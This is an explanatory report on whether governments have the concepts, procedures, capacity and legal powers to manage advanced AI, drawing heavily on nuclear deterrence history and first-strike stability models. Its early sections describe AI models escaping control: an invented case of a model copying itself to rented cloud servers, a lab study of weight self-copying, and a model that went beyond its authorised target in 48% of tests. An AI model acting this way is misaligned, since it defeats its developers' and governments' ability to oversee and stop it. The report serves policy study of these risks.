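# Whether governments and institutions have the concepts and capacity to manage advanced AI

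## What is being claimed, and the terms it needs

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) means today's most capable general-purpose AI systems and the stronger ones expected to follow. Private companies, called developers here, build nearly all of them. Governments are responsible for protecting the public if these systems fail or are misused, and many strategists, researchers and officials think governments are not ready to do so. Besides a shortage of laws, they believe that ministries, armed forces, courts and regulators lack some of the concepts they need to recognise what is happening, as well as the rules for deciding what to do and the means to do it.

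Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told Reuters in September 2026 that no government in the world is ready for the changes AI will bring, which is about as broad as the claim gets (*Governments worldwide are way behind on AI, says Bill Gates*, The Straits Times, 2026). Gates was an optimist about AI until recently, and he still expects it to help the world's poorest a great deal. His foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion over two years on widening access to it. He worries about jobs, attacks and addiction to AI companions. In the interview he gave no test for whether a government is ready, but in a memo published that August he described the institutions he wants. According to Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026), these would coordinate AI policy across fields as different as national security and taxation, and would include an international body with elements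 of nuclear inspection and aviation regulation. He added that he would probably support a credible plan for slowing AI worldwide, but did not expect to see one.

Specialists make narrower versions of the claim. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress*, an early example, says that existing governance lacked the institutions to prevent misuse and barely touched autonomous systems. In March 2025, Jim Mitre of RAND, an American policy research institute, asked a US Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million first-rate programmers. His testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), urged officials to plan ahead for contingencies such as an AI system that escapes control. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) judged that the US government's AI Action Plan left open questions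 about who has authority to do what. RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* describes governments' awareness of the most advanced AI as uneven. The Institute for Progress (IFP) reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called in July 2026 for the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Nearly all of these people study or build AI for a living, so they know the subject well but also have a professional stake in governments taking it seriously.

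### The systems in question

Much of the literature concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which writers define differently. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, use the term for a hypothetical system that matches or beats people at all or almost all cognitive tasks. Mitre's examples are more specific. One is a system good enough at finding holes in enemy cyber defences to give one country a decisive first strike, and the other is a system autonomous enough to count as an actor on the world stage. A system could fit either example and still be worse than people at much ordinary work. Superintelligence is a stronger notion, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. In *My open letter to Congress about AI* (December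 2026), Gates predicts that AI will soon be substantially better than people at most tasks, which is a higher level of skill than AGI requires but across a narrower range of tasks.

Two further terms bear on who can stop a system. An AI agent plans and carries out multi-step tasks, using tools, with little human intervention. Unlike a chatbot that returns an answer, an agent may write and run code, act on websites or hand parts of the job to other agents. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers set during training, are available for anyone to download. Its developer cannot recall downloaded copies, so a government cannot switch the model off by contacting a single company.

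As of late 2026, AI systems can finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) takes this figure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and reports that the length of task doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's own update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics problems. The model has also helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, and it can use ordinary software for work ranging from tax forms to circuit-board design. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra,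 attack a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both broke in on every completed run without human help, though the institute had disabled the safeguards in the public versions. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April. But when the research group Epoch AI tried six models on real office tasks from its own work, none met the standard it sets for an employee, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). The models do best on tasks where someone can check the answer and worse on tasks that call for judgement.

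### Four things a government may lack

"Not ready" can mean that a government lacks one or more of four things. It may lack a concept, meaning a category that lets officials recognise an event and distinguish it from similar ones. It may lack a decision procedure, meaning an agreed rule for who decides, on what information, by what test and by when. It may lack capacity, which is the staff, knowledge, money and tools to carry out its decisions. Or it may lack legal authority. Legal authority is part of capacity, but this report treats it separately because a government cannot hire or buy it. A legislature has to grant it, and even that may not be enough when the machines are in another country.

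An invented case shows how the four differ. It builds on an exercise suggested in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), in which governments imagine an unreleased model copying itself to rented cloud computers, then ask who would detect it, which agency would be responsible and what powers that agency would need. Suppose the developer is in one country and the rented computers are in another. An engineer notices the copy on a Friday evening. It is running and has an account in a false name, but nobody has been harmed so far. The engineer telephones the government.

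The official who takes the call must first decide what kind of event this is. Theft implies a thief and a cyberattack implies an attacker, and there may be neither. "Data breach" fits the copying but misses the fact that the data is now at work. The nearest term is loss of control, a situation in which an AI system acts outside anyone's control and regaining control is difficult or impossible. Unfortunately the published definitions disagree on just this sort of case:

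- *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) takes the developer's point of view. Control is lost once the developer can no longer reliably predict or steer the system, so the Friday copy probably qualifies at once.
- Bengio and colleagues require, in their glossary, that there be no clear path to regaining control. If the foreign cloud company can cut the copy off with one command, the event does not qualify.
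- *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses a wording in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and welcomes it because it keeps the term for catastrophes.

On Friday evening nobody knows whether other copies exist, so nobody knows whether the last two definitions apply. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes an AI policy practitioner who finds the term loss of control "poorly defined to date", and points out that it could cover both a chatbot that slips past a guardrail and a superintelligent agent that resists shutdown while gathering resources around the world. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also counts deliberate release as a route to loss of control, so a crime may have been committed at the engineer's company. Official classifications do not help much either. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Britain's national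 risk register treats AI as a slow-acting driver of other risks and has no place for it as a sudden emergency.

Even if the officials agree on a label, they still need to know who may ask the foreign government to shut down computers that other customers are using, whether the developer's word is enough evidence, and how long they can wait for better evidence. Without a procedure, they have to settle these questions during the event. Something similar happened in exercises that RAND Europe and its partners ran with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, which simulated a wave of criminal cyberattacks using an AI model. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* that participants who had no agreed triggers for a national crisis spent their time debating what they were facing.

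Capacity depends on whether anyone in government could have found the copy without the telephone call, and whether anyone there can now read the logs and search for more copies. It differs from a government capability, which is a specific action a government can take on a specific target, such as ordering a data centre to shut down a model. A ministry can have that capability on paper while employing nobody who could tell the data centre which machines to stop. The officials in the European exercises faced the same shortage of expertise and had to rely on the developer's own account of its model's risks.

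Finally, the officials may know exactly what to do but have no power to order it. Their courts have no jurisdiction over the rented computers, and even in their own country the law may only let them make requests. In the United States, GeekWire reports, an executive order of June 2026 asks developers, but does not require them, to let the government test their strongest models in the month before release. The model in this story had no release date, so even that request would not clearly apply to it.

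These shortages need different remedies, because governments can't create a missing category by recruiting or make up for a lack of engineers by passing a statute. The shortages also compound. Mengesha and colleagues rated how much a set of government capabilities would matter in various invented crises. In some loss-of-control scenarios, they found 12 of the 13 capabilities indispensable, so lacking any one of them would defeat the response. This is weak evidence, as they acknowledge, because they assigned the ratings themselves and covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities on their list. But the reasoning still holds for the Friday case, because detecting the copy achieves nothing if nobody has the authority to stop it.

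The case would require a model that has the ability to carry it out, a tendency to overstep, and surroundings that give it the access to do so. On ability, Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that models could not reliably pass the identity checks for renting cloud computers and could not operate independently for long. In at least one laboratory study, however, a model had copied to a new server the code and weights that researchers presented to it as its own. The February judgement about independent operation predates both the week-long tasks and the break-ins at the AI Security Institute, and it is no longer safe to rely on. OpenAI tested for overstepping with tasks that were difficult or impossible to complete within bounds, a design informed by a real incident. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and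 GPT-6 Astra never did. On those figures, the tendency varies a good deal between models and need not grow with ability.

### The general argument

Behind the particular complaints there is a common line of reasoning. Few writers set it out in full, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. Advanced AI creates situations that existing categories misdescribe.
2. Errors in such situations can be severe and hard to reverse.
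3. Institutions usually learn from experience: they revise their categories and rules after something has gone wrong.
4. AI changes faster than institutions learn in this way.
5. Institutions must therefore prepare beforehand.
6. They have not done so.

If all this is right, governments are not ready. The first four steps depend on one another. If the existing categories were adequate, existing plans would carry over, and if mistakes did little harm, governments could learn by making them, as they have with most technologies. The argument also rests on an unstated assumption that people can usefully prepare for something that has not happened yet. Mengesha and colleagues point out that an influenza pandemic headed Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the plans failed to account for the symptomless transmission that defined COVID-19. They propose preparing abilities that would be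 useful in many different emergencies. Bengio and colleagues describe the same difficulty as an "evidence dilemma", because a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for proof may leave the public exposed.

People dispute most of the steps. Nuclear weapons are the usual precedent in the debate over whether AI defeats existing categories, and Gates calls the milder comparison with personal computers and the internet "totally misleading". *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) instead describes a world of "normal AI accidents", where much of the response consists of resilience and risk management at every level from individuals to national governments. Both could be right about different events. In Mengesha and colleagues' pilot, existing institutions could absorb part of the shock from AI-assisted biological and cyber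 attacks, but had much less to offer against loss of control or an AI-assisted seizure of power.

The more than 100 experts behind Bengio and colleagues' assessment disagreed about how severe the risk of loss of control is. They found too little evidence to say whether the abilities and tendencies of current systems would grow into a serious risk.

The least controversial step is that institutions learn mainly from experience. Mengesha and colleagues cite a Chatham House study of the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19. In all three, the networks that handled the response formed during the crisis. There are exceptions. Dutch flood planners prepare for many possible futures at once, and the US government once derived a national list of emergency capabilities from 15 imagined disasters.

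The step about speed relies on growth in task length, which doubles every 3.6 months and so increases about tenfold each year. But task length measures what a model can do in a test, and some critics think institutions will have time to adapt because society adopts new technology slowly. The trend may also not last. Bengio and colleagues consider a plateau, a slowdown and a dramatic acceleration all plausible before 2030. IFP finds empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but finds that much less is understood about how far automation would speed up AI development.

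Several governments have founded AI safety institutes and updated their emergency plans, so the claim that governments have not prepared is too strong if taken literally. California has required developers to report serious incidents since January 2026, and the European Union has done so since August. Mengesha and colleagues list these measures but argue that a duty to report presumes a recipient who can trace the cause of an incident, contain it and repair the damage, and that the laws don't specify this part of the work. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about how much a government must do to count as prepared.

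## Missing concepts and the nuclear precedent

It is harder to show that a government lacks a concept than that it lacks engineers or legal powers. Governments also fail because they lack information or do not want to act, and these failures look much alike from outside. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would have prevented the mistake. If one more fact would have changed the decision, the government lacked information. If its leaders knew what to do but chose not to, they lacked will. If they had the facts and were willing to act, but drew the wrong conclusion because they put the facts in the wrong category, they lacked a concept.

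The usual example of a missing concept comes from nuclear strategy. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), the RAND mathematician Albert Wohlstetter criticised two writers for different kinds of mistake. The physicist Patrick Blackett had doubted in 1956 that anyone could make a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile. He was wrong because the relevant fact was secret. The journalist Richard Rovere believed that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter a Soviet Union with 10,000 missiles, since ten such bombs would do terrible damage. Wohlstetter replied that the bombs would probably never arrive. Even if the bombers were kept at ten separate sites in very strong shelters, he put the chance of one surviving a Soviet attack at about one in a million. Better figures would not have helped Rovere, because he was counting the weapons a country owns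 before an attack instead of those it has left afterwards.

### From the bomb to the treaty

Bernard Brodie was a naval theorist at Yale when the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb*, he dropped his work on sea power within days and began a book on nuclear strategy. In his essay for it, *Implications for Military Policy* (Brodie, 1946), he disagreed with J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the bomb's design, that it was a weapon for aggressors. Brodie thought this was true only if the aggressor did not fear retaliation. A country that expects to lose its own cities gains little by destroying the enemy's a few hours earlier. A good chance of retaliation, or even the belief in one, is enough to deter an attack. He concluded that the chief purpose of armed forces, which had been to win wars, must now be to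 avert them.

Brodie feared that the armed forces would not adjust. The US Navy was about to explode atomic bombs near some 97 ships. The test would show how widely a fleet should spread out, but not whether a country that had lost its cities and factories would have any use for one.

Brodie wanted the United States to guarantee that it could retaliate, but many later writers assumed that owning the bomb was enough. Wohlstetter counted Winston Churchill, George Kennan and the young Henry Kissinger among them. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the United States sped up its bomber and missile programmes to keep pace. Wohlstetter thought this missed the point, because a single old bomb could destroy many new aircraft and missiles on the ground. Deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear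 attack. He broke it down into six hurdles. The force must be affordable and safe to run in peacetime, survive the attack, receive an order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the air defences, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation.

Two countries are in a state of mutual assured destruction (MAD) when each can destroy the other even after being struck first. *The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023) reports a 1962 American intelligence estimate that Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans even after a successful American first strike. MAD implies that each country is safer if its enemy's retaliatory force is secure, since an enemy that fears losing its missiles has a reason to fire them first.

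The economist Thomas Schelling worked out what this meant for policy. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (1960), he noticed a widespread change in thinking "in the last year or so". Weapons that could kill civilians but not hit the enemy's missiles now seemed less dangerous, because they gave nobody a reason to strike first. Enemies might even help to make each other's forces more secure. Schelling and Morton Halperin developed the idea in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). Their definition, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), treats arms control as an enlargement of military strategy that was "still only dimly perceived". The historian Marc Trachtenberg, quoted in Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), wrote that most senior officers found such theories odd. The theories seemed to imply that the United States should leave Soviet missiles untargeted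 and perhaps its own cities undefended.

Missile defence was the hardest case, because shielding a city can threaten other countries even though it seems harmless. A defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles an enemy has left after a first strike, so the country that owns it may be tempted to strike first. In June 1967 President Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) describes this as the first time the United States argued to Soviet leaders that defences should be limited. Kosygin was not persuaded. In the American record, Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, he answers that offensive weapons were the root of the trouble. He also thought that talks on cutting military budgets would be academic while the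 Vietnam War continued. The first objection is a disagreement over concepts and the second is a matter of will, and it is hard to tell from the record which counted for more.

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It limited each country to two defended sites, with 100 interceptors at each, so that the other's retaliatory missiles could still get through (Atomic Archive, *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*).

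Brodie's idea came months after the bomb, Wohlstetter's article 13 years after it, and Schelling and Halperin's book 16 years after it. The 1972 treaty came 27 years after the bomb and 23 years after the first Soviet test in 1949. Some agreements came sooner. Kissinger and Allison point out that the two countries banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, to protect their citizens from fallout, while each was still seeking superiority. So rivals can agree on some things without sharing a theory. The 1972 treaty also had causes other than theory. Adler traces the idea from American experts to Washington and then to Moscow, but lists other Soviet motives, including fear of America's technological lead, a wish to lock in parity and the hope of freeing money for the civilian economy.

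### The argument that AI has no equivalent

Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser when the treaty was signed, spent much of his last years on AI. He wrote *The Age of AI* (2021) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. Gardels summarises their argument in *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*. Cold War planners could locate and count troops, ships and warheads, but nobody can measure a rival's AI and cyber capabilities in the same way, so nobody can tell how much superiority is enough. Attacks may also come from untraceable addresses. This undermines Brodie's assumption that a country would always know who had attacked it.

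The three authors want rival powers to compare their doctrines before a crisis and agree on ways to give leaders more time to decide during one. Gizmodo's *Countries and Companies Have No Idea What Each Other Are Working On* adds, based on the book, that the major powers do not yet have a shared vocabulary for beginning such talks.

Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison credit nuclear strategists with a "conceptual arsenal" that included deterrence, its extension to allies, and the distinction between first and second strikes. For AI, they can only call for someone to begin a systematic study of its long-range implications. Kissinger wrote his last book, *Genesis* (2024), with Schmidt and Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft. Reiss (2025), in *Time is running out to tackle the dangers posed by AI*, reports its warning that humanity has at most a decade to get AI right, and notes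 that there is still no consensus on which risks are unacceptable. The book's proposals include a supranational body to license AI production and a joint American and Chinese protocol. Reiss doubts both, partly because other countries would have to accept a permanently subordinate position.

Other writers see the same gap. Iskander Rehman, writing for the Modern War Institute, finds no body of strategic thought that quite rivals nuclear deterrence theory. Schmidt has said that "we do not have a theory of deterrence going forward", in remarks Jaworek reported for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, thinks the world badly needs an AI counterpart to Kissinger's 1957 book on nuclear weapons. But Ferguson himself says that academic theorists never accepted that book's theory of limited nuclear war, so an AI counterpart could also become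 famous without giving experts a concept they agree on.

### How far the analogy holds

The clearest difference is ownership. In *The National Insecurity of AI*, Allison stresses that governments invented nuclear weapons and kept control of them, whereas private companies decide which AI models to train and what to reveal about them. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states can design regulations. A theory about how two governments threaten each other leaves these companies out. If a foreign state poisoned an American developer's data in peacetime, officials could call it a commercial crime or an attack on the United States. Rehman notes that no declared American policy settles which companies are off limits, so officials seem to lack a category for such cases. But private ownership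 is not always a conceptual problem. Rehman recalls that Lincoln took over the telegraph network, and Allison dismisses nationalising AI companies mainly because American politics would not allow it.

Civilian use makes counting harder. A warhead has one purpose, so a limit on warheads barely affects civilians. The same AI model can do office work and attack computer networks, so a limit on it would affect both. The nuclear age had a milder version of this problem. In 1946 the United States proposed a plan for international control, rejected by the Soviet Union, that would have barred countries from making bombs while promoting peaceful nuclear energy.

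Kissinger and Allison also point out that AI is digital, whereas nuclear weapons are physical objects that inspectors can count. This is right about finished models, especially open-weight ones, but less true of the means of producing them. They wrote in 2023 that only the United States and China had the computing capacity to train the most advanced models, and Ferguson lists advanced chip factories and lithography machines among the constraints on the race. Inspectors could count some of those things, even if they could never count the copies of a model.

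There has been no AI event as unmistakable as Hiroshima, and there may never be one. The United States detected the 1949 Soviet nuclear test with aircraft carrying paper filters that caught radioactive dust, and some senior officials still refused to believe it. Rehman expects no comparable signal to reveal the first superintelligence, which people may recognise only gradually. He adds that technologies with broad uses, such as electricity, have taken years or decades to spread. But the nuclear record suggests that a dramatic event does more to strengthen the will to act than to supply the concepts needed to act well. Hiroshima prompted Brodie's idea, but it did not lead people to ask which bombers would survive an attack. Sputnik was hard to miss, but according to Wohlstetter, Americans drew the wrong lesson from it.

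In practice, the two cases differ most in verification. The negotiators of 1972 turned a worry about defences into rules that each country could check for itself. They limited the number of launchers, kept the two permitted sites at least 1,300 kilometres apart, and required early-warning radars to be on the border and face outwards. No treaty does the same for AI models, whose deployment Kissinger and Allison describe as hard to observe.

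Nuclear security is essentially about controlling people. Rehman observes that AI safety also requires controlling a system that might outwit its makers, a problem with no counterpart in nuclear strategy.

### Objections from the same history

One objection comes from Allison himself, who finds today's AI thinkers confused, but no more so than their nuclear predecessors. For example, Henry Stimson, who had just helped to win the war as US secretary of war, proposed sharing the atomic monopoly with Stalin and Churchill. If clever people needed 16 years to arrive at arms control, it is hardly surprising that AI has no equivalent yet. This is a fair defence of the thinkers, but it does not make the delay safe. A 27-year wait for a treaty, counted from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, would end in 2049.

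Luck may have mattered more than the concepts. President Kennedy put the risk of nuclear war in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even, even though the work of Brodie, Wohlstetter and Schelling was already in print. Allison attributes the long peace to "grace and good fortune" as well as wise statecraft. The United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002 and no nuclear war has followed, so the treaty cannot have been essential for the whole period. A single run of history cannot show how much the concepts contributed, so it is also weak evidence that the world could get through the arrival of advanced AI without them.

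The claim that rivals have no shared vocabulary is out of date if taken literally. Specialists speak of alignment, loss of control and open-weight models, and some have proposed a counterpart to MAD called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. According to Reiss, President Biden and President Xi agreed in November 2024 that there must always be a human in the nuclear chain of command. But a shared phrase may hide a disagreement. Rehman cites the Stanford researcher Herbert Lin, who finds it often unclear whether "humans in the loop" covers the assessment of early-warning data. One government might let AI judge whether missiles are on the way while another forbids it, and both could claim to have kept the agreement.

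### What would count as having the concepts

A single agreed definition is too much to expect, since nuclear strategists never had one. Arms Control Wonk lists Schelling and Halperin's definition of arms control alongside three rival definitions from the same two years. Kissinger's was about keeping an equilibrium between retaliatory forces, while Robert Bowie's covered any agreement by which several powers regulate their military capability. The strategists also disagreed on some hard cases. Donald Brennan, who edited one of the founding volumes, disagreed with his colleagues when they came to oppose missile defence. Even so, Kissinger and Schelling could both have called a row of unprotected bombers dangerous for the same reason.

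A more reasonable standard is that officials who separately apply a concept to a new case should usually reach the same answer, and that the answer should sometimes change what they do, even against their instincts. For dealings between rivals, the other government must also recognise the concept, and it must be possible to express it in terms of things an outsider can observe. Second-strike capability had changed how strategists judged weapons by about 1960, but the American and Soviet governments did not build a treaty around it until 1972.

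By this standard, there are a few partial concepts for managing AI. "Loss of control" does not yet classify cases reliably, since its competing definitions disagree about the model that copied itself. Two rivals agreed to Biden and Xi's statement, but it does not specify what the human must do. The proposal in *The Age of AI* to lengthen decision time may be the most promising. Officials can measure decision time in minutes, both sides would gain from having more of it, and the proposal would give officials a reason to reject some fast automated systems that their own armed forces might want. Governments would still have to agree on how many minutes are enough and how to check that a rival had allowed for them.

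## Strategic stability between nuclear powers

Strategic stability connects most of what the nuclear strategists thought about, from second-strike forces to missile defence, so it is a fair test of whether their concepts still work once AI is involved. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) defines it in two ways. In the narrow sense, nuclear powers have a stable relationship if none of them has an incentive to attempt a disarming first strike, a nuclear attack intended to destroy an enemy's ability to retaliate. In the broad sense, their relationship is stable if they do not fight each other at all. India and Pakistan fought a war in 2025, so their relationship was clearly unstable in the broad sense. India attacked infrastructure related to nuclear weapons during the war, according to Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). But neither country used a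 nuclear weapon, and possibly neither ever thought it would gain by using one first.

The narrow definition is better for judging weapons. Countries go to war over territory, ideology and other things that have little to do with where they keep their missiles, and a definition that covers all of these doesn't help them decide which missiles to build. Under narrow stability, no country has to attack merely for fear of being attacked. War can still break out, but only because somebody deliberately chooses it, as Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*.

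Arms-race stability is a separate condition, in which no country feels it must build more or better weapons because its present ones might not survive a first strike. A decision to strike takes minutes or days, while a build-up takes years, so a country can remove the immediate danger of a strike by making the arms race worse. If two rivals keep adding submarines and decoys, each may stay safe from a surprise attack and never be tempted to launch one, while the cost and distrust keep growing.

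### When striking first looks better

Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, assessed American and Soviet forces by comparing the cost of striking first with the cost of waiting and perhaps being struck. A simple version of their comparison needs only three numbers. Suppose a crisis has begun. Let A be the damage a country expects to suffer if it strikes first, which depends on how much of the enemy's force survives to retaliate. Let B be the damage it expects if the enemy strikes first, and let q be the probability its leaders give to that happening. Assume for now that waiting costs nothing if no attack comes. Waiting then costs q × B on average, while striking costs A, so striking looks better when

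q × B > A, or equivalently q > A/B.

Suppose a country would suffer 100 units of harm if its enemy struck first, and 90 if it struck first itself, because the enemy's forces are secure enough to retaliate. Striking would look better than waiting only if its leaders were more than 90% sure that an attack was coming. If they found a way to destroy more of the enemy's forces, and this reduced the harm from striking first to 45, the threshold would fall to 45%. Leaders who thought there was an even chance of attack would then strike instead of waiting, even though the enemy's intentions had not changed.

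The rival can do this calculation too. Suppose only one country's A falls to 45. Its rival still faces a threshold of 0.9, but now knows that the first country needs less provocation, so the rival's estimate of q rises. The rival might put its missiles on alert as a precaution, and the first country would then see the alert and raise its own estimate. This is why Kent and his colleagues defined stability by what each superpower believes about the other's motives as well as by what each could gain.

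The calculation leaves out anything a country might gain by winning, which *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes. Suppose a first strike succeeds with probability π, and failure brings retaliation that does damage D. Leaving aside a fixed loss from acting, the strike is justified only if victory is worth at least (1 − π) × D/π. If D is 100, victory must be worth about 11 when the strike has a 90% chance of success, 100 when it has a 50% chance, and 900 when it has a 10% chance. A secure retaliatory force therefore deters countries that would attack for gain as well as those that would attack out of fear.

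Neither formula predicts what leaders will do. For four years after 1945, the United States was the only nuclear power and the Soviet Union could not have retaliated in kind, yet the United States did not attack it. The formulas are useful for working out whether a new technology gives leaders more or less reason to strike.

### How AI could lower the threshold

In an interview that 80,000 Hours published in March 2026, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed the main ways AI could weaken a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. AI could help the attacker find the country's weapons, shoot down those that survive the first strike, or stop the order to launch them.

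Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar and distorts sound, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI might detect them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellite radar that picks up surface wakes. Horowitz adds that countries could place sensors in narrow passages such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Soviet submarines had to pass through that gap during the Cold War, and for a time the US Navy tracked them well, though never well enough to destroy them all at once.

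Detecting submarines more reliably would be difficult because the search area is tens of millions of square miles, underwater drones have little endurance, and some of the sensors would have to sit in waters where the enemy could sabotage them. The enemy could also play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers to mislead the sensors. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable retaliatory forces for at least 20 years.

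Mobile missiles look more vulnerable. Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks that drive between hiding places. The United States probably already has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and pictures from military parades could help train software to recognise the trucks. In most published models, the attacker does not need a truck's exact position, because it can bombard the whole area with nuclear warheads. Its supply of warheads is limited, so software that shrinks the search area would let it target more trucks. But the defender has cheap countermeasures that do not require advanced AI, such as netting over roads, dummy trucks and faster driving.

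Missile defence would stop the missiles that survive a first strike. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest in *Superintelligence Strategy* that AI might produce a defence good enough to eliminate an adversary's ability to strike back. Together with other such weapons, this could give one state a "strategic monopoly" on power. AI could certainly help predict a missile's path and tell warheads from decoys. But the defender would have under 30 minutes to hit perhaps hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound, and decoys usually cost less than interceptors. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

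Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, found that the superpowers could build modest defences against accidental launches and attacks by third countries without undermining stability, although the first phase of America's planned defences seemed to exceed that level. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing to cross an ocean, or a bomb smuggled into the country in advance.

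Winter-Levy finds cyberattack the most plausible possibility and the hardest to assess. Missiles are useless if nobody can order their launch, and the American command network has more than 150 separate systems, from infrared satellites to airborne command posts. Even delaying the order would give an attacker time to hunt for missile-carrying submarines and trucks.

In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon recommends disconnecting command systems from outside networks far more rigorously and using printed tables of random codes. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that disconnection is not enough, because the Stuxnet attack reached an Iranian nuclear plant that was cut off from the internet. They also describe war games that Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran with military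 officers, officials and academics. Many players who could exploit a weakness in the enemy's nuclear command system did so, and in one scenario between 11% and 21% of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack. Real leaders would probably be more careful, because their cities would be at risk.

AI has become much better at cyberattack since the interview, as the AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra showed. A nuclear command system is a harder target than a simulated company network, because attackers know less about it and cannot rehearse on the real system without appearing to start a war. Defenders can also use AI. Even so, reassurances from 2025 about cyberattack have become outdated faster than those about submarines, because the ocean is still as hard to see through as it was then.

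Mistaken beliefs about a rival's capabilities can do damage even if the rival has gained no new ones. The political scientist Sarah Kreps, in the same volume as Fearon, argues that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell how much progress their rivals have made. Each side may then assume the worst and raise its estimate of q. Karl Mueller adds that a government could go to war to prevent a disarming strike that was never technically possible.

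Leaders can be equally wrong about their own side. Horowitz describes "hype periods", in which people think a technology works better than it does. A president who wrongly believes that software has found every enemy submarine would underestimate A.

Kreps proposes that countries develop AGI quickly and let rivals follow their progress, for example through published test results and records of computing use. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher writing in the same volume, thinks speed is dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety. Kreps acknowledges that her argument depends on openness that a country with a lead might not want to grant.

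Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, trace several pathways from AI development to nuclear war:

- Swarms of autonomous weapons could do serious harm without clearly crossing a nuclear red line, until the victim threatened force to stop them. They might also destroy command posts and missiles very quickly. The harm would make leaders more fearful and so raise q, and the speed would lower A.
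- AI-assisted intelligence could reveal where an enemy keeps its weapons, or merely give the impression of having done so. Countries afraid of losing their weapons would edge towards launching on ambiguous signs of attack.
- AI in military decision-making could leave leaders less time to correct errors or to telephone each other, although well-designed systems might instead make decisions more reliable.
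- A country might start a preventive war because it expects a rival's AGI to dominate it later.

They argue that a race makes all of this worse by raising tension and leaving less time to negotiate.

The last pathway does not fit the simple formula, which assumes that waiting does no harm if no attack comes. Let C be the loss from waiting and then falling under a rival's domination without being attacked. Striking now looks better when q > (A − C)/(B − C). With A at 45 and B at 100, a C of 20 lowers the threshold from 0.45 to about 0.31. If C is greater than A, striking looks better whatever the value of q, and leaders might attack a rival they were sure would never strike first.

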